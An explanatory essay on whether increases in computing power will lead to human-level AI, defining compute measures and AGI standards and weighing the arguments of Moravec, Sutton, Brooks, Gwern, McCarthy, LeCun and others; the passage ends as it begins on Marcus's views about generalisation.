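# Whether growing computing power will bring AI to human-level performance across tasks

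## Computing power, narrow skill and human-level performance defined

Computers have become many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster since research on artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s, and AI researchers have long disagreed about how much of their progress came from that growth. The disagreement matters most for forecasting whether more computing power will eventually produce human-level AI, meaning a system that matches competent people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people call this, or something close to it, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question is imprecise because "more computing power" can refer to several different quantities, and a system can meet one published standard for "human level" while falling well short of another.

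### Counting operations

A processor carries out very simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, or copying one from memory. Engineers once rated machines by how many millions of instructions they completed per second, or MIPS. The reference machine was the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of 1977, rated at 1 MIPS. A fast desktop processor of 2019 reached about 750,000. By the mid-1980s engineers joked that MIPS stood for "Meaningless Indicator of Processor Speed", because instructions differ in how much work they do. One may copy a single number, while another, on a different machine, multiplies a whole row of them.

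AI researchers count arithmetic instead. Their unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, a string of digits with an exponent, which lets one format hold both very large and very small values. One FLOP, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026), is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of such numbers. FLOP is a total and FLOP/s is a rate, as miles are to miles per hour. (Writers often use "FLOPS" for either, so it pays to check which one they mean.)

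Total computation is the rate multiplied by the running time. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, performs 10^15 × 10^6 = 10^21 FLOP. Ten such chips would perform the same total in a little over a day, provided the work can be divided among them without slowing them down.

That figure is theoretical, because real chips fall short of their advertised peak. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's method notes for its database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent. At that rate, the chip above would manage 3 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* attributes the loss mostly to chips sitting idle while they wait for data from memory or results from other chips. The same method can estimate the compute used to train real systems. OpenAI reported that its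 image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work on one V100 chip, whose peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 30 per cent utilisation and 86,400 seconds to the day, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Conventions for counting operations differ a little. The EU AI Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment", which includes storing a value. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that developers count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, because the total number of operations is the "primary driver of capabilities". That reason assumes one side of the dispute over hardware. These differences affect an estimate less than lack of information does. Epoch AI gives its most confident entries a margin of a factor of three either way, and its speculative ones,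 including GPT-4, a factor of about thirty.

### Training, answering and serial speed

When people predict what "more processing power" will do for AI, they may mean any of three quantities, which do not rise together.

**Training compute** is the total number of operations that go into producing a model. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, most of which act as the strengths of connections between simple units. During training a computer runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb for the cost. Running one example forward through the network takes about two FLOP per connection (a multiplication and an addition), and working out the corrections takes about twice as much again, which makes six in all:

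training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

For a language model, an example here is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Training an imaginary model with 10^11 parameters once on 10^13 tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A single chip running at 40 per cent of its peak of 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips would need seventeen days.

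**Inference compute** is what the finished model uses each time someone runs it. Its parameters are no longer being corrected, so it needs only about two FLOP per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token for the imaginary model. (Some designs use only part of the network for each token, and then only the active part counts.) A 500-token answer takes 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises about a hundredfold, even though the parameters stay the same. A developer can therefore apply more compute to a problem either by training a bigger model or by letting the existing one work for longer.

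**Serial speed** is how quickly one step can follow another. It matters when a step needs the result of the one before. A language model writes its tokens in order, each depending on those before it, so at 100 tokens a second, 50,000 tokens of reasoning take more than eight minutes. Splitting the model over several chips shortens each step up to a point. Beyond that, extra chips let the operator answer more people at once but don't make each answer faster.

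Comparisons with the brain often confuse the rate of computation with the total amount. The number of operations a brain performs per second can be compared with the speed of a running machine. That rate alone is not enough to determine the total number of operations needed to train a system with a brain's abilities.

### Moore's law and the buying of chips

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. This trend, known as Moore's law, has continued partly because companies planned around it, and no physical principle guarantees it. For decades the smaller transistors also switched faster, so the same program ran faster on each new machine. That stopped in the 2000s. Intel's Pentium 4 Extreme Edition of 2003 ran at 3.2 billion clock cycles a second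 and reached about 9,700 million instructions per second (MIPS), while a 64-core AMD Threadripper of 2020 ran at 4.35 billion cycles a second and reached about 2.4 million MIPS. The faster clock accounted for a factor of only 1.4 in that 240-fold gain. Nearly all the rest came from having 64 processing cores, each of which did almost three times as much per cycle.

Since then, extra transistors have mostly allowed chips to do more work in parallel. This suits neural networks, because their arithmetic consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which can be split among many chips. At one doubling every two years, chips take twenty years to become a thousand times more capable. A developer can get the same increase in training compute sooner by renting a hundred times as many chips and running them for ten times as long. Training compute can therefore grow much faster than Moore's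 law, but limits on budgets or electricity can halt that growth while transistors are still shrinking.

### Narrow systems and general ability

A chess program is a narrow system. The best ones beat every human player but cannot write a letter or explain the rules to a beginner. A language model can do both, and can also translate and write some software, although it may well lose to the chess program at chess. It learns by predicting the next token in a text, and because text covers so many subjects, a model that predicts it well learns a good deal besides grammar.

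Narrow skill differs from human-level performance in breadth, which is easy to confuse with strength. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), treats the two as separate dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that AGI arrived when machines "started to have language". By that definition, AGI arrived years ago, in systems too weak to do a person's job. Agüera y Arcas also remarked that others now use AGI to mean something superhuman. Human-level AI in the ordinary sense needs both breadth and strength.

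People also disagree about what breadth means. The AI Act calls a model general-purpose if, among other things, it can already competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* that "general" means that a system can acquire new knowledge in any domain. A model that knows a great deal but stops learning when its training ends could meet the Act's criterion but not his.

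### Competing standards for human-level AI

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same when his company released GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, and the standards they do have give different answers.

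OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hassabis has a much more demanding definition, in which AGI would show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or found a new genre of art. He would also require physical skill like that of athletes. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, deliberately chose a more modest definition, an AI that equals the majority of human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". This excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people, and he concedes that it also excludes most actual jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them.

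The most exact definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked experts to forecast AGI. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, beat a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and not cost too much.

| Standard | Work covered | Human comparison | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
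| OpenAI charter | Most economically valuable work, with no exemption for physical work | "Humans", not further specified | None |
| Hassabis, to Kantrowitz | Every cognitive capability, plus physical skill | The best scientists, artists and athletes | None |
| Mollick, in One Useful Thing | Most intellectual tasks possible on a computer | Most human experts | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025 | Five times the cost of equivalent human labour |

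Suppose an AI system with no body outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly every non-physical task they do, from drafting contracts to auditing accounts, but costs eight times as much to run as they cost to employ. It passes Mollick's test but fails the Forecasting Research Institute's, solely because of its price. It also fails Hassabis's, at least because it has no body. Whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on how much of the economy's valuable work is physical and how that value is measured. If the cost of computing halves, the same system meets the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, because it now costs four times as much as the professionals and the limit is five. Cheaper hardware can therefore make a system meet that standard without any gain in ability, but not the other three.

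The standards also cannot be ranked from easiest to hardest. A machine that had all the abilities Hassabis lists but cost fifty times as much as a human would meet his standard and fail the survey's. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a similar problem with the definition used by the forecasting site Metaculus. That definition includes a robotics requirement, which could make it harder to meet than doing remote office work. But it does not require long periods of independent work, so a model could also meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

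Independent effort is where a good performance on tasks and a good performance in a job come apart. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, settled on a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to fill the first issues. He would have been impressed by the plan from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, and he suspected that it would need a few hours of human help a week. A standard that asks for good plans and one that asks for a going concern would grade that differently. (His own verdict on the model was "almost" AGI.)

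### Three views and what divides them

One long-standing view holds that computing power determines how fast AI advances, and that researchers find workable methods fairly soon after machines become fast enough to run them. Another holds that human-level AI requires ideas nobody has had yet, which no amount of hardware will supply. A third holds that machines gain skills one by one and may never reach general ability, however many skills they gain.

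People do not always belong to one camp. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he guesses AGI needs one or two more big innovations, but he is certain that large models like today's will be a key component.

Part of the disagreement is over how much computation a brain performs, and whether matching that figure in a machine would help predict when human-level AI will arrive. Past forecasts offer a partial check on that reasoning. People also disagree about how much AI improves with a tenfold increase in compute, how much of its progress comes from better algorithms, and whether a system that improves at many separate tasks gets better at tasks it has never met. Even someone who thinks hardware is the deciding factor on all these points must still estimate how long computing power can keep growing.

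## The view that computing power sets the pace

People who think computing power decides how fast AI advances make one of two claims. The weak claim is that AI needs a great deal of compute, and that researchers find working methods sooner when they have faster machines. The strong claim is that existing methods would reach human level if run at a large enough scale, so that all AI still needs is more chips, data, electricity and the money to pay for them. Demis Hassabis accepts only the weak claim, because he expects AGI to need one or two more big innovations as well as large models.

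### Raw power and the problem of flight

Hans Moravec made an early and forceful case for hardware in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), written while he was a graduate student at Stanford working on robots that could see. He started with animals. The last common ancestor of vertebrates and molluscs was something like a hydra, a tiny creature with a primitive net of nerves. Both lines later evolved large brains and eyes that form images. Moravec described a film in which an octopus struggled for a long time with a corked fishbowl containing a lobster, then wrapped three arms round the bowl and one round the cork, and pulled. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago, and birds do well on difficult learning tests using brain regions that mammals lack.

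Moravec concluded that intelligence need not be as hard to build as people assumed, because evolution had produced it several times independently. He also noticed that behaviour gets richer as the number of nerve cells grows, from about a thousand in a slug to a million in a bee and a billion in animals with image-forming eyes. These observations are decent evidence that problem-solving does not depend on one lucky design, but weaker evidence about human-level ability because, as Moravec acknowledged, no other species has developed a culture comparable to the human one.

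Moravec's best-known argument is an analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but people who tried it without enough power for their weight, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-driven aircraft, found it "heartbreakingly difficult". With a strong enough engine, even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers could then improve the wings by experimenting with mediocre aeroplanes, which is much quicker than deriving the ideal wing from first principles. Moravec thought AI researchers were trying to work out intelligence from first principles because they lacked the computing power to experiment.

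The analogy works only if AI has a crude design that would succeed with enough computing power, as a shingle would fly with enough engine power. Moravec believed it did, writing that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which the machines of the day were too slow to run. A brute-force method tries possibilities in bulk instead of working out which ones deserve attention. In chess, it examines every sequence of moves as far ahead as time allows. The strong claim depends most on the existence of such solutions, which Moravec asserted in half a sentence.

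He gave specific figures for how little computing power researchers had. Stanford's computer, a PDP-10, took at least ten seconds to apply one simple filter to a picture of 256 by 256 points, even with carefully hand-written code. Most researchers shared the machine and programmed in a convenient but slow language, which he estimated left them with about a thousandth of its capacity. He estimated that a human nervous system was about a million times more powerful than such a computer.

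Moravec thought this shortage both slowed the work and sent people looking for methods that needed little computing power in areas where they had no evidence that any existed. With more power, he argued, they could have tested competing schemes against each other and used the results to find improvements, and better software tools would have sped up the next round of work. The early systems would be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement", but he expected this approach to produce systems as clever as any that theorists could design, and to do so sooner.

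Moravec tried to explain why so few of his colleagues agreed. He recalled that in the early days of AI, many people had suspected that their machines were much too small. They stopped mentioning it, partly from wishful thinking and partly because they feared that funders would decide AI was impractical. He also saw some snobbery among influential researchers, who wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with laws of intelligence to discover, and looked down on the idea that the main problems were engineering and scale. Moravec expected progress to need "occasional insights into sub-problems" as well as scale, so the 1976 essay is mostly an argument for the weak claim, despite his confidence about brute force.

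### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Given the essay's argument, Moravec had to explain why AI had made little progress even though computers had become ten times better every five years. If hardware sets the pace, the field should have advanced rapidly.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argues that AI researchers never received the faster hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew about a hundred thousandfold, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because researchers used the gains to buy cheaper machines for more people. In the 1950s the few AI centres had used the largest computers in existence. Funding then fell, and in the 1960s they used medium-sized machines that cost a few million dollars and delivered a good fraction of 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s a research group could get 1 MIPS from a $100,000 Vax. A few years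 later an individual could get about the same from a $10,000 Sun-3 workstation, and by 1990 from a $1,000 personal computer.

At that point prices could hardly fall further, so speed rose instead. The computers available to AI programs reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec linked this added power to new abilities. At 1 MIPS a vision program could track a white line, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. At 10 MIPS, programs read printed text using hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition developed the same way. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which had learned word patterns from hundreds of hours of recordings and could understand several thousand words from any English speaker.

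These examples don't isolate the effect of hardware, since the methods changed along with the machines. Moravec would reply with the weak claim again, that faster machines made the new methods practical. His reason would be that a program that weighs many hypotheses has more settings than a programmer can adjust by hand.

Computer chess gave Moravec something closer to a controlled comparison. From 1960 onward, IBM, Control Data, Cray and others sponsored chess programs and lent them their best machines, so chess programs were not stuck at 1 MIPS for decades and kept improving. The first full chess program, in 1958, "played atrociously", and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec attributed this improvement to a few good ideas and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. The comparison is imperfect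 because, as he noted, the prestige of chess also attracted talented programmers and chip designers. Chess also suits brute-force search unusually well, because its rules are exact and nothing is hidden from either player.

By 1998 Moravec was leaning towards the strong claim that growing computing power is enough, because the necessary ideas will come as it grows. He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He compared computer performance to a flood that had reached the foothills and would eventually cover the peaks.

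### The bitter lesson

Moravec had observed that as machines got faster, programs learned more and contained less hand-written knowledge. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through trial, error and reward), turned the same observation into advice. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that the biggest lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that can use more and more computation end up far ahead of the alternatives.

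Sutton's explanation is that the available compute barely changes over a single research project, so the surest way to get a better result is to build in what human experts know. Over a somewhat longer period, compute becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it start to perform better. The expert knowledge may then get in the way, because it tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra compute harder to use. Sutton saw no reason in principle why a researcher couldn't pursue both approaches, but time spent on one can't be spent on the other, and people become attached to the approach they chose.

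He supported this with four histories:

- In chess, most researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and they watched with dismay as deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov.
- In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge. Twenty years after the chess result, programs overtook that work by searching on a large scale and by playing against themselves to learn how to judge a position.
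- In speech recognition, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from data how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. Neural networks, which use still less human knowledge and more computation, later improved on those.
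- In computer vision, early researchers programmed their systems to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced all of these.

Sutton concluded from this that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, the two kinds of method that "seem to scale arbitrarily". He also argued that what people know about space, objects or other agents is endlessly complicated, so researchers should stop trying to write it down and instead build only methods that can discover it.

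The histories Sutton cites are less tidy than he presents them. Deep Blue searched on a vast scale, but according to Moravec it also had a large database of openings and endgames, and its builders had tuned its scoring of positions with grandmasters' help. Sutton also chose four fields in which a general method had already succeeded. He named no general method that used a great deal of computing and failed, and without such cases it is hard to tell how reliable the pattern is.

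Sutton does not hold the strong claim, though readers often take *The Bitter Lesson* as a statement of it. He said later in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that researchers still need "fancy algorithms", but that these must improve as computation grows.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton six days after the essay came out. Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, argued that human ingenuity had not gone away and that researchers were just spending it in a different place. His first example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. It applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so that it can recognise a cat in the corner as easily as one in the middle. People designed that feature in. Brooks thought that making a network learn it from scratch would multiply the cost of training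 by many orders of magnitude. (Sutton had conceded the point in passing, since he listed convolution among the few notions that modern vision systems keep.)

He also described what can go wrong when designers leave knowledge out. One network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver would do so, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Working out an object's true colour under changing light is difficult, and the network had not learned to do it from tens of millions of training images. A developer could collect and label better images, but Brooks regarded that as another way of building knowledge in.

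His remaining arguments were about the resources AI required. Networks could need billions of examples where a person needs a handful, and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest ones. Moore's law was slowing, and shrinking chips no longer made them more efficient as it once had. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain. Companies were designing specialised chips to reduce power use, which took more human design work. He wrote that a fair accounting would include the total cost of a solution, and that every solution so far had required "substantial amounts of human ingenuity".

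Parts of Brooks's argument soon became outdated. By 2020 researchers had trained image models such as iGPT and the Vision Transformer, which use the same general design as language models and leave out most of the assumptions about images that convolution builds in. These models performed competitively with the best specialised networks. Training compute also kept growing as Moore's law slowed, because developers bought more chips. Brooks was right that this growth would put the largest models out of reach of universities. He also called the arrangement unsustainable, but companies have so far sustained it.

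His point about ingenuity has held up better. It counts against the view that compute is sufficient, but it is a much weaker objection to Sutton, who wanted clever people to work on learning methods instead of on chess or phonetics.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton is not sure that language models bear out the bitter lesson, though they look like its greatest success because developers improved them largely by training bigger networks on more text. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel told him that people cite his essay to justify scaling up such models. Sutton replied that they are a way of using massive computation, "up to the limits of the Internet", but also of putting in a lot of human knowledge. That knowledge comes from the text they imitate, which records what people have already worked out.

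He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Such a system would act, see what happened, and adjust, and it would never run out of data. If that happens, language models will be one more knowledge-heavy approach that worked well for a while and was then replaced by a more scalable one.

Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience, noting that models trained to solve mathematical problems had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world. He granted that the two approaches could be combined in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in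 practice. He admitted that he was speculating about the reason.

That prediction rests on the same historical cases as the essay, but Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an observation about one seventy-year period and need not hold for the next seventy years. In the later interview with Sequoia Capital, he settled on calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

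### The scaling hypothesis

The clearest statement of the strong claim came from OpenAI, a lab outside the universities. In May 2020 it announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had changed little apart from the scale. Yet GPT-3 could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt with no further training, which GPT-2 mostly could not do.

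The essayist Gwern Branwen had expected the returns to shrink at GPT-3's size. When they did not, he argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" on a scale that nobody could yet reach, and that networks should keep getting more intelligent as compute grows. He credited the idea to a few early neural-network researchers and thought Moravec's old hardware curves were holding up. He also considered GPT-3's design obsolete and its training crude, which strengthened his case because a poor method had improved so much through size alone. Unlike Sutton, he thought that many of the abilities researchers believed to require fancy algorithms would appear without them.

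Gwern offered a tentative explanation of why. A network can predict text by memorising it or by learning the rule that generated it. Memorising the answers to a few thousand sums is easier than learning to add, but a training set drawn from the whole internet contains far too many sums to memorise, and at some point the most efficient way to predict them all is to do the arithmetic. If the data also contain thousands of different kinds of task, the most efficient solution may be a general ability to work out what each new task requires. On this account, broad ability comes from training that is too varied for shortcuts, and a large model has enough capacity to learn the underlying rules.

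He called these questions "heavily debated" and acknowledged a gap in the argument. Researchers could predict how a model's error would fall with scale, but not which abilities would come with each reduction. In a May 2022 follow-up, Gwern reported that "the curves have not bent", referring to the fall in error.

By 2025 the hypothesis was shaping business plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he meant mainly training compute, data and inference compute. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input is multiplied by ten. Increasing resources from 1 unit to 10 would therefore add as much intelligence as increasing them from 100 to 1,000, though the first increase takes 9 extra units and the second takes 900.

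Altman nevertheless saw no reason for investment to stop growing, because the price of using any given level of AI was falling about tenfold a year and he believed each further step of intelligence was worth enormously more than the last. His claim that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains comes very close to the strong claim. However, he runs a company that has to raise that money. Nobody can check his equation as he wrote it, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

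Robotics is a hard test for this view, because Moravec expected hand-eye coordination to be among the last human abilities that machines would match, and Sutton doubts that a machine can learn about the physical world from text. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, its employee Alex Albert wrote that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too", in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Anthropic says the model controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for, and it published a video of robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, the company reports that Fable 5.2 beat the other frontier models in the comparison and most systems built specifically for robots.

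Sutton's lesson would lead one to expect a general model to outperform most of the specialists. But extra compute may not have been responsible, because a new model usually differs from the last in its data and training methods as well as its scale. The figures also come from the developer, and the benchmark is a simulation. Sutton puts little trust in simulations. He told Sequoia Capital that they cannot capture even the friction and wear in a robot's motors.

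## The view that ideas are missing and hardware cannot supply them

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, read the 1976 essay on raw power and doubted its conclusions. He gave his reasons in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a page of notes in a file dated seventeen days after Moravec's essay. McCarthy made three separate claims about hardware:

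- The AI ideas of the day might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power.
- The computers of the day could already reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough.
- The shortest path to AI might still include the million-fold increase in power that Moravec wanted.

These claims are compatible, because faster hardware could be neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for AI and still be the quickest way for researchers to find the program they lack. People who now say that ideas are missing agree with McCarthy that known methods fall short, but they rarely add that a 1970s computer would have been enough. Many accept that fast machines help in the search for better methods.

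McCarthy also called Moravec's remark about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and suggested a way to test it. By Moravec's own estimates, a computer would need 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to fully process a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points, and the newer KL-10 would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could run it slowly on one picture and show the result.

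This is a fair test of a finished program, because one that is merely too slow will still give the right answer if given enough time. It works badly for a program that has to learn first, since the learning may take longer than anyone can wait.

### A language model on a 1970s computer

McCarthy (2007) still held in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy used to joke that the missing breakthroughs would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

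Language models allow a rough check on this. Take a small one, with a billion parameters, and a computer that carries out a million instructions a second (1 MIPS). Assume, generously, that each arithmetic operation takes one instruction. At two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × 10^9 operations per token ÷ 10^6 operations per second = 2,000 seconds per token

The machine would need 33 minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) and eleven and a half days to produce a 500-token answer. The model also would not fit in memory. At one byte per parameter it takes up a billion bytes, and a machine of that class had roughly a million, so the machine would have to read the parameters from disk in pieces for every token.

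Training the same model on 20 billion tokens takes far more computation, 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The table gives the times for the 1 MIPS machine and the two faster machines McCarthy mentioned, assuming each runs at full speed and has enough memory.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time for one token | Time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | 10^6 | 33 minutes | 3.8 million years |
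| A million times faster | 10^12 | 2 thousandths of a second | 3.8 years |
| A billion times faster | 10^15 | 2 millionths of a second | 33 hours |

With the methods researchers now know, McCarthy was wrong about existing computers by a huge margin, and a model this small is nowhere near human level. The table also shows why his slow-run test can mislead. Someone who had thought of the modern language model in 1976 could not have demonstrated it, so McCarthy could reasonably have kept believing that no such method existed.

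The calculation cannot rule out a much better program that nobody has found. McCarthy expected one because he thought that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people, its programmers do not understand the mental mechanism that lets people do the job efficiently. The brute-force program that beat the world chess champion examined 200 million positions a second, and he expected programs to need far fewer once people understood how humans play.

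A few limits apply to any program. A camera that takes ten pictures a second, each with 1,000 by 1,000 points, produces ten million values a second, and a 1 MIPS machine could not read them all. McCarthy was therefore wise to say "perhaps" about vision. His claim could still be true for slow, abstract reasoning, but nobody has produced a program that supports it.

McCarthy's doubt about the ideas of 1976 has held up better. A modern AI chip that peaks at 10^15 operations a second is roughly the billion-fold faster machine he imagined, and nobody has reached human-level AI by running the programs of 1976 on one. The standard method for training neural networks with many layers spread in the 1980s, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. McCarthy did not foresee that the new ideas would come from neural networks, though. In his notes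 he rejected what he took to be Moravec's argument for them, that animals have them, on the grounds that evolution cannot reach every possible design.

### Two barriers on McCarthy's list

McCarthy's 2007 article records which ideas seemed to be missing before the recent advances. He wrote that Go programs were "very bad players" despite considerable effort. He thought this was because they had no mechanism for dividing the board into smaller positions, analysing each one, and then working out how they affect each other, as human players do mentally. He also wrote that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading.

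In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its networks learned to judge positions by training on human games and playing against themselves, and a search procedure used those judgements to decide which moves to examine. Nobody had programmed the mechanism that McCarthy described. AlphaGo required new methods as well as far more computation.

Scale mattered more for learning by reading. GPT-3 outperformed GPT-2 mainly because it was bigger, but both models used the transformer, which was a new idea. McCarthy was right that Go and reading needed ideas that researchers did not have in 2007. But the ideas that worked were general learning methods, and they added little to the understanding of how humans do either task.

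### LeCun on text and the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2018 Turing Award, argues that language models lack an adequate model of the world and that more text will not give them one. A world model, in his sense, is a system that predicts what will happen next, given the current state of the world and an imagined action. With such a system, a robot can predict that a push would send a cup off the table, and choose a gentler push. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun as saying that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous.

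LeCun does not think that developers can train AI on video the same way they train language models on text. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so it can give a probability to every possible next token. There are far too many possible video frames for that. People can predict that a dropped glass will break, but not where each splinter will land, and a program that must predict every pixel wastes computation on the splinters. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* describes his alternative, a design called JEPA. It converts a video into a more abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable detail, and makes its predictions about that description.

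Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), a team that included LeCun, tested this with a method from research on infants. Psychologists show a baby something impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and look for signs of surprise. The team found that LeCun's kind of model had learned that objects continue to exist and keep their shape. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that also accept images or video, scored closer to chance. This is decent evidence that how a model learns matters, as well as how much data it learns from. However, some of the researchers had invented the design they were testing, and noticing an impossible event is much easier than planning a useful action.

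LeCun has underestimated text before. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says he was surprised by how well simple prediction works for text, after spending at least ten years on prediction for video. Language model developers have also stopped relying on text alone. LeCun told his audience at Brown that current systems were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". Anthropic's results with Claude Fable 5.2 and simulated robots, from seven months later, are evidence that "completely" was too strong.

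An agent can sometimes succeed without good predictions too. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. This works where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, so LeCun's argument is strongest for irreversible actions.

He also objects, in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, that language models cannot really search for an answer, and he calls making them write out their steps a "very, very inefficient" way to approach reasoning. He may be right about the inefficiency, but the practice has achieved a lot. From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a long attempt, a program grades the result, and the training makes every step of a successful attempt more likely. The gold-medal result in mathematics that Patel raised with Sutton followed in 2025.

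Developers got that result by combining scale with a new method, which itself depended on scale. A model learns from this method only when some of its attempts succeed, so developers had to start with a large model that already solved some of the problems. Cheaper hardware also partly makes up for a technique whose main fault is that it wastes computation.

### Marcus and Sutskever on generalisation

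The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle new cases reliably only when those cases resemble their training examples. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly, but given the odd number 1111, it answered 1110, because no training example had ended in 1. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy. Marcus concluded that AI needs to combine networks with symbolic programs, which apply an explicit rule to any input.

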